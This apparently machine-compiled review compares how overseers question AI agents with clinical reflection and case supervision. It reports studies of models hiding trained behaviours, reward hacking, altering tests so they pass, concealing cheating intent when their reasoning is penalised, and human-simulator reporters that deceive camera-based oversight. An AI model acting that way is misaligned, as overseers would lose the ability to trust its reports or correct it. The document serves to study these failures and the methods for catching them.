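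Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied behaviours that came from training instead of instructions. They trained many versions of a model, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known peculiarity, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single add-on, the introspection adapter, to make each version describe its own peculiarity. They tested the adapter on 56 unfamiliar models that other researchers had trained to behave badly and not to admit it. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

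The adapter worked less well on a model with a more general aim, which was to get high scores. This model had learned dozens of ways to exploit flaws in how developers score answers. It described 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but it never reported the aim itself. An overseer would have had to work out what the behaviours had in common.

Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter often made models describe peculiarities they did not have. Some models do this even without an adapter. In Cooney, Africa and Irving's *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, including inventing citations, in its answers to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in no more than 2.5%. An investigator should therefore ask a model without the suspected fault the same questions before treating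 an admission as evidence.

Methods for detecting lies are also hard to test. Researchers often test them on models trained to make false statements, but Cooney and colleagues found that many such models could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If a method fails to get the truth out of one of these models, the only reason may be that the model no longer holds a different belief.

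Improvements after training can be misleading too. In an experiment described in *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained models on true or false answers to questions such as whether a writer was male or female, then tested them on unrelated measures of honesty. The training changed the models' behaviour by the same amount whether the answers were true or false. Without that comparison, the researchers might have wrongly attributed the change to honesty training.

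### The diamond and the camera

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what the model was hiding because they had put it there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to report facts that its trainers cannot check. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner can watch the vault through a camera but cannot follow the system's complicated actions.

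The system considers many possible sequences of actions and predicts what the camera will show after each. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to such videos. Suppose one sequence lets a thief take the diamond but leaves the camera showing a false image of it. The predicted video looks good, so the system may choose that sequence. But to predict the false image, the system must have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera. Information like this, which the system uses but the owner cannot see, is called latent knowledge.

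The obvious way to find out whether an agent has failed is to ask it. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter", a part of the model that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions, such as whether a diamond the system is guarding is still on its pedestal. Developers train the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. But two very different kinds of reporter could pass this training. A **direct translator** puts the system's understanding of events into words. A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the diamond on video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

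| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera with a picture | Obvious tampering | No | No |
| The thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect false image | The diamond | No | Yes |

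Both reporters earn the same reward in every case but the last, which the trainers can't use because they don't know the right answer. If they include it by mistake, they will mark "yes" as correct and penalise the direct translator for telling the truth, so errors in the training data favour the human simulator.

More cameras and more careful people would help. Christiano and colleagues support using independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor. Their worst-case argument shows that good performance on easy questions cannot rule out a human simulator, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

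A similar problem could affect confessions. Suppose an agent alters a test so that it always passes, and the judge sees only the passing result. A confession that reports no violation will score as well as if the agent had done the work properly. The log can help with this kind of context gap because it may reveal the change, but it may not help with a capability gap.

In a reply to Barak and colleagues, one critic accepted that confessions could expose problems people would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. But the critic objected that when a model says "this is fine" about work a person can't evaluate, checking the confession is as hard as checking the work.

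Another reply argued that the rewards could instead encourage a model to hide its failures. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession down. If the penalties are similar, the model will do better by confessing to something minor and leaving out the tampering. OpenAI's researchers responded that they were exploring judges with more computing time and heavy penalties for leaving tampering out, though those penalties still depend on the judge finding out about it.

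### What later research has and has not solved

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem more precise. It defines honesty mathematically, using diagrams of cause and effect to separate what a person can observe from what is hidden. Friedl, Ward and colleagues say that a natural but undesirable way for a model to generalise from its training is to give answers that people would judge to be true instead of honest ones.

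There is encouraging evidence that capable models can state their beliefs accurately when asked. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about an event from many different responses, then compared this with its answer to a single question about the event's probability. For the best models, the single answer gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses. Weaker models' answers were much less informative. The result does not show that a model would answer as accurately after training that rewarded it for agreeing with a mistaken grader.

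*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and telling it which level applies. Developers could then ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. This works only if the model extends the pattern beyond the best evaluator used in training, and the vault example shows why success at the lower levels can't guarantee that it will.

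The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, takes a different approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It aims to distinguish a prediction in which the diamond stays in the vault from one in which someone tampers with the camera, even though the two look identical on camera. It proposes looking for signs that the model reached its prediction in an unusual way, so that an overseer can investigate even if the model never mentions tampering.

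In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) built a more realistic test by training models to find security flaws in code but withhold them when the overseer seemed not to know the answer. The models had to resist attempts to extract this information without losing their ability to find the flaws. The strongest model was much harder to get answers from than earlier test models, so earlier tests may have overstated how well extraction methods work.

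Separate lie detectors might help where self-reports fail, but they have trouble with unfamiliar cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On new kinds of lies, these detectors barely outperformed models simply told to look for lies, and larger models told to do the same often did better than the detectors. Using a detector during training is also risky because the model may learn to evade it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that such training reduced deception under the right conditions, which included a detector that caught a high proportion of lies and strong limits on how far training could change the model.

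## Can clinicians and AI agents find their mistakes by reflection?

Reflection can help doctors and AI models find mistakes, mainly when they recheck the evidence. Doctors who compare a first diagnosis with the findings in the case correct many of their errors on difficult cases. There is much weaker support for exercises in which clinicians examine their own thoughts and feelings. In an early test of AI models, GPT-4 got fewer school maths problems right after rechecking its answers unaided, but more right when an outside signal showed which answers needed correcting.

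### Reflecting during the work and after it

Reflective practice means deliberately examining one's own actions and reasoning to improve them. Donald Schön popularised the idea in his 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*, which distinguishes two kinds of reflection. Reflection-in-action happens while the professional is still working. A therapist notices that a client has gone quiet, wonders whether her last question was too blunt, and changes course. Reflection-on-action happens afterwards, when she reviews the session and asks what she could have done differently. In published work, "reflection" usually refers to reflection-on-action, according to *Reflective practice and health sciences librarians*.

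Schön argued that professionals handle routine problems largely by intuition and stop to reflect when something surprises them. So a therapist who misses a warning sign may never reflect on it.

Training programmes try to make reflection routine by giving it a structure. *Reflective practice in clinical psychology* (Lilienfeld and Basterfield, 2020) describes an influential six-stage version from 1988. The trainee describes what happened, examines her thoughts and feelings, judges what went well and badly, analyses the interaction, decides what she might have done differently, and plans for next time. Australia's psychology board requires trainees to keep a journal of reflections throughout their internship.

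A journal starts from memory. Interpersonal process recall, which the psychologist Norman Kagan and his colleagues developed in the 1960s, starts from a recording:

1. Soon after a recorded session, the clinician watches it with a second person, the inquirer.
2. The clinician controls the playback and stops it whenever she remembers a thought or feeling from that moment.
3. She says what she was thinking, or what she wanted to say and didn't.
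4. The inquirer asks short, open questions, such as what she thought the client wanted from her, without judging or teaching.
5. She restarts the recording and continues to the next such moment.

Suppose the recording shows a therapist changing the subject when a client mentions drinking. She pauses the recording and says she felt out of her depth. The recording proves that she changed the subject, but her explanation still depends on her memory, and she may be inferring it from what she has just watched.

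### Deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis

Diagnosis is easier to study than therapy because researchers can write cases with a known correct answer. The best-tested method is deliberate reflection. Mamede and Schmidt illustrate it in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* with the case of a 48-year-old former smoker. He arrives at an emergency department after a sudden attack of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness on the stairs. Two earlier attacks had passed within hours.

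The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, say asthma. She then lists the findings that support it (wheezing, attacks after exercise), the findings that count against it (his age, no history of allergy), and the findings she would expect with asthma but that are missing from the case. Next she names an alternative, such as a clot in the lung, and makes the same three lists for it. Finally, she ranks the diagnoses.

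Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, tested reflection on 42 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) in Brazil. The residents diagnosed 16 simple and complex cases. Reflection improved their diagnoses of the complex cases but made no difference to the simple ones. Mamede and Schmidt (2017) report in a review, *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, that the gain on complex cases was close to 40% or more in this experiment and a later one.

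The later experiment also included medical students, whose results were different. Reflection helped them on simple cases, but on complex cases they did worse than when they answered intuitively. Mamede and Schmidt think this is because reflection draws on knowledge the doctor already has. If students don't know the right disease, reflecting only gives them more arguments for a wrong one.

Other experiments deliberately led doctors to wrong diagnoses. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents in Rotterdam first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different causes. Finally, they reconsidered those four using deliberate reflection. The table gives average scores out of 4.

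| Residents | Other cases, quick diagnosis | Look-alike cases, quick diagnosis | Look-alike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents seem to have shown availability bias (overestimating the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind), but the first-year residents did not. Reflection improved both groups' scores, though the second-years still earned only about half the marks.

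Reading about a disease can mislead doctors too. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about, compared with 0.70 on cases that resembled the other. Reflection brought their accuracy back to the unbiased level.

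In both experiments, every resident reflected on a case they had already diagnosed once, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge a study in which simply making people work through a case again helped as much as deliberate reflection.

Knowledge can also protect doctors from bias in advance. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, had 91 residents compare easily confused diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. When the researchers later tried to mislead them with a recent case, residents who had not studied the relevant group of diseases were twice as likely as those who had to give the wrong diagnosis that case suggested.

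### What doctors look at when they think again

In their 2017 review, Mamede and Schmidt found that reflection helped most when doctors already had a diagnosis and followed specific instructions for checking it, and that a general request to think again helped less. Dermatologists who reviewed each of their diagnoses improved by about 10%. Experts reading heart tracings gained nothing from a second look unless they had a checklist of features to inspect.

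Doctors also rarely choose to reconsider a diagnosis. In one study, they could reconsider any of their diagnoses but did so for only 8%, although their accuracy was around 60%. The diagnoses they picked were less accurate than average, so they had some idea of where they had gone wrong. Their average score on those cases rose from 0.64 to 0.90 out of 2, but their average across all cases rose only from 1.20 to 1.22.

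In one experiment, medical students' diagnoses improved with a checklist that directed them back to features of the case, but not with a checklist of questions about their thinking, such as whether any bias had affected their judgement.

Some trials of reflection have found no benefit. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared short and long versions of guided reflection with first impressions among 186 students and found no benefit from either. A study of almost 400 clinicians also found none. Mamede and Schmidt reply that the clinicians in that study had to name three possible diagnoses at the start, which left little room for the findings to suggest a new one. That may be right, though they are defending their own method. If so, a procedure that stops working after a small change in its instructions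 will be hard to use on a busy ward.

Doctors may not pick up the habit either, so someone may have to prompt them each time. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents studied examples of deliberate reflection and explained it on video. One to three weeks later, they diagnosed new cases no more accurately than a control group and reported no more contradictory evidence.

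Nearly all of these experiments used written cases that contained everything needed for the diagnosis. In a clinic, the doctor has to gather the findings herself, and reflecting on the file won't give her the result of a test she never ordered.

### The case against introspection

Lilienfeld and Basterfield want clinicians to be reflective but doubt that the usual exercises achieve this. They compare these exercises to asking drivers to reflect on how they feel about driving. Thoughtful drivers may well be safer, but the exercise might only make drivers more confident.

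People have limited access to the causes of their own behaviour. A trainee who writes about how a session changed her beliefs may be giving a plausible explanation rather than the actual cause. People also notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. When they look for bias in their own thinking, they find none, because most biases are unconscious, and they conclude that they are objective. Yet in a survey of 120 psychologists with forensic interests, 93% endorsed introspection as a way to reduce bias.

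Lilienfeld and Basterfield add that clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to where their mistakes are. Therapists tend to overrate their own skill, and across 36 studies the correlation between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy was only .15. Experience doesn't reliably correct this, because therapists get ambiguous feedback. For example, dissatisfied patients are more likely to leave early, so a poor therapist may be left with patients who seem content.

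They knew of no published study in clinical psychology that had tested whether reflective exercises improved patients' outcomes or clinicians' judgements. They are careful to call this an absence of evidence. Their own argument is indirect, since most of it comes from general research on thinking.

The journal that carried the article, Clinical Psychology: Science and Practice, published two replies in 2020. Nadine Kaslow and Rachel Ammirati called in their title for "synergy" between psychological science and competency frameworks, the lists of skills that training programmes expect of students. Jack Schaffer and Emil Rodolfa wrote the other reply. Kaslow and Rodolfa had both worked on the competency approach that made reflective practice a basic professional skill, so each reply had an author whose work the article criticised.

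Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. *Dealing with insecurity*, a study of trainee psychotherapists, cites evidence that skill in self-reflection benefits therapy, though it says there is no agreement on what effective self-reflection is. This is compatible with the criticism, because good therapists may be reflective even if keeping a journal doesn't make anyone more reflective. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that hospital doctors had fewer readmissions after they used a guided tool to review why earlier patients had been readmitted. Those doctors began with a known bad outcome, which most therapists don't have when they write in their journals.

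The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lilienfeld and Basterfield recommend testing techniques such as "consider the opposite", in which people look for reasons they might be wrong, and they cite the Rotterdam experiment as a promising example. Listing the findings against a diagnosis is much the same technique.

### Can a model correct itself by checking again?

Researchers use "reflection" to describe an AI model rechecking an answer, explaining how it reached that answer, or reporting on its own internal processes. A model may do one of these well and another badly.

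Early work on self-checking was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review and improve its answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When they used the answer key to stop GPT-4 once its answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. That comparison overstates the benefit of outside feedback, because the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, and a user who had the answer key wouldn't need the model.

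A 2025 experiment suggests that models can often fix errors that they leave uncorrected in their own work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui gave 14 open models the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the models failed to correct nearly two thirds of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference. These models had not been trained to reason at length before answering, so the figure should not be applied to current agents.

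Newer models do check themselves as they work. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that a model rewarded for correct final answers began to stop and reconsider earlier steps, although nobody had shown it how. This is a model's nearest equivalent to reflection-in-action. The training still used outside evidence, comparing the model's answers with known solutions or running its code.

Even a strong model checks better with a procedure. In the November 2026 study of coding agents' reports described earlier, GPT-6 Astra caught many more unfaithful claims when it was told what to look for and to compare each claim with the records. It was checking other agents' reports, so we can only infer that it would gain as much when checking its own.

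### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, so an overseer who reads it may not learn why the model answered as it did. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote plausible arguments for it when it was wrong. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer and gave no worked examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

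Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note giving the supposed answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. When models switched in this way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A reader could therefore learn something from a mention of the hint but could conclude very little from its absence.

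A model's account of its method can be wrong even when its answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This looks like the trainee who gives a plausible story about her own beliefs, although the causes may have little in common.

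Written reasoning can reveal more when the model needs it to do the task. A model can use a hint without working anything out, but it may need several steps to understand a conflict between a test and a specification. In the October 2026 study of cheating agents described earlier, the agents recognised such a conflict in their reasoning far more often than they explained it to the user.

Developers can make a model's reasoning useless for detecting misbehaviour by penalising the model for what it writes there. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised an experimental OpenAI model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When this training pressure was strong, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

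### Can a model report its internal states?

To test introspection, researchers need to know what is happening inside a model independently of its self-reports. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) approached this indirectly by training models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to predict their own responses to hypothetical questions. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the records didn't contain. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

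Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He added that pattern to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. It almost never claimed to notice an injected thought when he had added nothing.

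A second experiment is more relevant to oversight. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and explain why it had chosen it. The model's answer therefore drew on its earlier internal activity, and altering that activity could make the answer wrong.

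Anthropic describes this ability as "limited but functional". A 20% detection rate is scientifically interesting, but it is far too low for an overseer to be reassured when an agent reports "I noticed nothing unusual".

Other tools try to read the internal activity directly. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own internal activity in ordinary language. Anthropic's later natural language autoencoders also turn Claude's internal activity into text. A fluent translation may still be wrong. Researchers can check it when they have planted the thought themselves, but on ordinary work they have no known answer to compare it with.

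### Does outside evidence make the difference?

Two experiments, one from each field, nearly isolate the effect of evidence. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (2013), 191 residents examined a simulator that reproduces the sounds and pulses of a heart patient, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it using a checklist. Half could re-examine the simulator while reconsidering. According to Mamede and Schmidt's 2017 review, reconsidering helped only that half.

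It isn't clear how going back helped the residents. It did not make their reported findings more accurate, though it should have if they were picking up signs they had missed. It made them slightly more confident, while those who had to rely on memory became slightly less confident.

In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Cassano and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs for 50 hard problems. The model could test its code, write a reflection on what went wrong, or do both before trying again.

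| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

GPT-4 did better only when it both had test results and reflected on them. Each difference was four problems, so chance could explain some of them, and GPT-4 is now an old model. It also wrote the tests itself, so the outside evidence came from running the code, and a badly chosen test could still have misled it.

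These results, together with the checklist and maths experiments, reasonably support the claim for problems that have a checkable answer, though it may hold for different reasons in the two fields. The claim remains a plausible guess for psychotherapy, because nobody appears to have compared reflection from a recording with reflection from memory and measured how patients did.

An overseer could adapt deliberate reflection for an AI agent's final report instead of asking the agent whether it is sure. She could ask it to cite the tool result that supports each claim, list any results that count against the claim, and name any missing results that should exist if the claim were true. An agent that had written "All tests pass" after only searching the test files would have no test run to cite. No study has tested this procedure on agents' reports. The procedure would miss the hidden setting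 that excludes half of a program's tests, unless the agent or the overseer knew how many tests should have run.

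## What can an overseer learn by asking about the case?

By asking questions, an overseer can bring out doubts and evidence that a clinician or an AI agent had left out, but will often miss facts they have no reason to suspect. In one trial, doctors who followed a structured format for presenting patients voiced about twice as many uncertainties as those who presented in the usual way. In a 2023 experiment, people who questioned one adviser about a story they couldn't read chose the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 84% when a second adviser argued for the opposite answer.

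### Reviewing a case without seeing the patient

Case review is a structured discussion in which the supervisee presents a case and the supervisor questions it. Suppose a trainee doctor has just examined a three-year-old whom her supervisor has not seen. A thorough review covers five things:

1. **Presentation.** The trainee describes what she found: three days of fever and cough, and fast breathing.
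2. **Explanation.** She says what she thinks is wrong, in this case pneumonia, and which findings led her there.
3. **Alternatives.** She names other possible causes, such as a viral infection or asthma.
4. **Evidence against.** She points out findings that don't fit pneumonia well, such as a chest that sounds clear.
5. **Next step.** She proposes what to do, perhaps a chest X-ray, and says what result would change her mind.

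The third and fourth steps resemble deliberate reflection, except that a second person can ask about things the trainee has not considered. Small children sometimes inhale food, so the supervisor might ask whether the cough began after the child choked on something. If the trainee never asked the parents, the supervisor has found a gap in the history without meeting the child. She thought of the question because she knows what makes three-year-olds cough. An overseer less skilled than the agent has a harder time finding such gaps.

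Even experienced supervisors miss things when they hear only the presentation. In *Supervision in the outpatient clinic* (Gennis and Gennis, 1993), senior doctors at a teaching clinic recorded their impressions after a resident's presentation and again after seeing the patient themselves. The second time, they judged the patients to be more seriously ill, rated the residents' performance lower, and frequently changed the diagnosis or treatment. But seeing patients doubled the time they spent on supervision, and they considered it valuable for treatment in only 27% of cases. It is hard to predict which cases those will be, because the supervisor has to decide whether to see the patient based on a presentation that may make the illness sound milder than it is.

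More systematic questioning does not always solve this. In the trial of chart-stimulated recall described earlier, interviewers worked through a list of techniques with the clinician, and the scores were still inflated.

### Two formats from medical teaching

Trainees who present a case without guidance tend to recite facts. *SNAPPS*, by Wolpaw, Wolpaw and Papp, describes a relatively passive learner who reports the patient's history and examination and waits for the teacher to respond. The teacher hears very little of the trainee's reasoning. Medical educators have developed two short formats to draw out that reasoning.

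In the **one-minute preceptor**, a five-step teaching method, the teacher (or preceptor) gets the trainee to commit to a diagnosis, asks for the evidence behind it, teaches a general rule, says what the trainee did well, and corrects mistakes. Committing comes first because a trainee who has only listed symptoms has not yet said anything the teacher can challenge.

In **SNAPPS**, the trainee leads the discussion through six steps. She summarises the history and findings, narrows the possible diagnoses to two or three, and analyses them by comparing one with another. She then probes the teacher about anything she is unsure of, plans the treatment, and selects a topic from the case to study. *Guiding Midwives to Precept Students* reports that the format carries no penalty for a wrong diagnosis or for asking questions. This removes one of the reasons supervisees give for staying quiet.

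Fagundes, Ibiapina and colleagues (2020) compared the two formats in *Case presentation methods*, a randomised trial with 60 Brazilian medical students. Each student read one simple and one complex written case and presented both to a paediatrician. The table gives averages, or the percentage of students who got the answer right.

| | Simple case: SNAPPS | Simple case: one-minute preceptor | Complex case: SNAPPS | Complex case: one-minute preceptor |
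|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given for the likeliest diagnosis | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Questions and uncertainties | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Correct diagnosis | 97% | 93% | 90% | 77% |
| Right treatment plan | 93% | 70% | 97% | 67% |
| Length of session, in minutes | 7.6 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 8.8 |

Students expressed about the same amount of reasoning in both formats, but those using SNAPPS voiced many more uncertainties. They were also more likely to propose the right treatment, perhaps because the paediatrician had cleared up their doubts during the discussion. The differences in diagnosis were not statistically significant. The SNAPPS students had watched a demonstration of their format and carried a card listing its steps, while the others knew only what their presentation should cover. The paediatrician who heard the presentations also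 scored the recordings, as did one other person, and she knew which format each student had used.

In *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, Jain, Rao and Jinadani (2019) tested SNAPPS on real hospital patients. Eighteen residents in India gave 54 presentations, half with SNAPPS and half in the usual way. Residents using SNAPPS raised 2.19 uncertainties per presentation, compared with 1.07 for the others, and justified more of their alternative diagnoses. Jain and colleagues conclude that the format did not lengthen presentations, but their figures show an increase from 5.6 to 7.2 minutes. In *Effectiveness of SNAPPS Implementation in the Family Medicine Residency Program in Erbil*, a similar trial in Iraq, presentations became about a minute and a half shorter, so the effect on time may depend on how long the usual presentations are.

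The kinds of uncertainty that trainees raise matter as well as the number. Wolpaw, Côté and colleagues (2012), in *Student uncertainties drive teaching during case presentations*, analysed recordings from an earlier randomised study. Of the 44 uncertainties that students raised with SNAPPS, 24 were about diagnostic reasoning, compared with 9 of the 38 raised in ordinary presentations. The two groups did not differ significantly in their uncertainties about clinical findings. SNAPPS therefore seems to help students mainly to raise doubts about what the facts mean. A supervisor who has not seen the patient also needs to hear doubts about the facts themselves, such as whether the patient's chest really sounded clear.

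Some evidence suggests that a better presentation helps the supervisor as well as the trainee. In *Effectiveness of the one-minute preceptor model for diagnosing the patient* (2004), 116 teachers watched scripted videos of case discussions. After a discussion that used the one-minute preceptor, they diagnosed the patient as well as or better than after a traditional one, and they were more confident in their ratings of the student. Because actors followed a script, the experiment shows what teachers can do with the information the format is meant to bring out, but not how reliably real students provide it.

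Two reviews found that the evidence is weak overall. *One‐minute preceptor and SNAPPS for clinical reasoning* (Teixeira Ferraz Grünewald, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) concluded that both formats help and that SNAPPS helps more, but most of the studies it found were of low quality. *Effects of SNAPPS in clinical reasoning teaching* (Flores-Cohaila, Vizcarra-Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) found five randomised trials of SNAPPS, none of which measured its effect on patients.

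SNAPPS also requires trainees to raise uncertainties, so it isn't surprising that they raise more of them. The count does not show whether they raised the important ones. An overseer who tells an AI agent to list its uncertainties will probably get a list too, but it may not include the important ones. This is an inference from trials that all involved medical trainees.

### Supervising a trainee who has used AI

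A trainee who has consulted a chatbot about a patient may know the tool better than her supervisor does. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, proposes a form of case review for this situation. It warns that trainees may lose skills, never develop them, or learn the chatbot's mistakes. In one study it cites, more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers that a language model gave about clinical cases.

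The DEFT-AI procedure has four parts: diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. The supervisor first asks how the trainee reached her diagnosis, which tool she used, what she typed, and whether she challenged the answer with further prompts. The supervisor also asks whether the chatbot's suggestion added to the trainee's reasoning or replaced it. Next, they discuss the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the evidence that the tool is suitable for this purpose. The trainee then reflects on what she missed and receives feedback. Finally, the supervisor teaches her what she needs to know about the illness and about using AI. The supervisor may also ask her to present some cases without AI, to see how much she depends on it.

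The supervisor can do most of this without being an expert on the chatbot, because she can compare its suggestion with clinical guidelines and with her own knowledge of the illness. She can also ask to see the chat. If the trainee typed "Confirm that this is pneumonia", the chatbot's agreement is very little evidence that the diagnosis is right. Abdulnour and colleagues propose this procedure but do not report a trial of it. It also depends on the supervisor's medical skill, so it would not help much if she knew less medicine than both the trainee and the chatbot.

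An overseer could ask similar questions of an AI agent that has delegated work to subagents. She could request the exact instructions the agent gave them and the reports it received, so that she does not have to rely on its summary.

### One adviser or two

AI researchers have studied a similar problem by asking a person, the judge, to answer questions about a short story that only the judge's advisers can read. The judge sees each question with two possible answers, one of which is right.

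In **consultancy**, the judge questions one adviser, whom the researchers assign to argue for one of the answers. That answer is wrong half of the time, and the judge isn't told when. In **debate**, two advisers argue for opposite answers, and each can dispute the other's claims.

Advisers can support their arguments with quotations, and software confirms that each quotation matches the story word for word. The judge can therefore trust the quoted words even if she trusts nothing else the adviser says. The closest equivalent for an AI agent would be an extract from its log that software had matched against the original.

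In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used mostly skilled student debaters as advisers, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in their place. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser and tested both people and AI models as judges. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

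| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate did better in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the one that used GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the only adviser and argued for the wrong answer, judges rejected that answer 87% of the time. Human advisers who argued alone for the wrong answer convinced judges in 40% of cases. Khan and colleagues got stronger arguments from GPT-4 Turbo by having it write 16 versions of each and using the one that another model rated most persuasive.

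All of these models are now old, but one 2024 result is still a reason for caution. As Khan and colleagues made the advisers more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In a debate, persuasive skill helped the adviser with the right answer more than its opponent. In a consultancy, the single adviser faced no opposition, and greater skill made wrong answers more convincing. An overseer who questions one agent is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. If training has rewarded the agent for answers that people find convincing, its mistakes may be harder for her to catch, although neither experiment tested agents reporting on their own work.

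Accurate quotations did not make up for the lack of an opponent. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. An accurate quotation can still mislead. For example, an adviser arguing that a character forgave her brother might quote her saying "I forgive you" when the next line reveals that she was lying. In a debate, the other adviser would quote that line, but in a consultancy the judge would have to think of asking what came next.

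Michael and colleagues found this weakness when they examined the judges' mistakes. Judges got the answer wrong in about 25 of the 96 consultancies with human advisers. In 52% of those, the judge could not get the key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. Mistakes in debates had different causes. In 46% of them, the adviser with the right answer had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either adviser could reply to the other.

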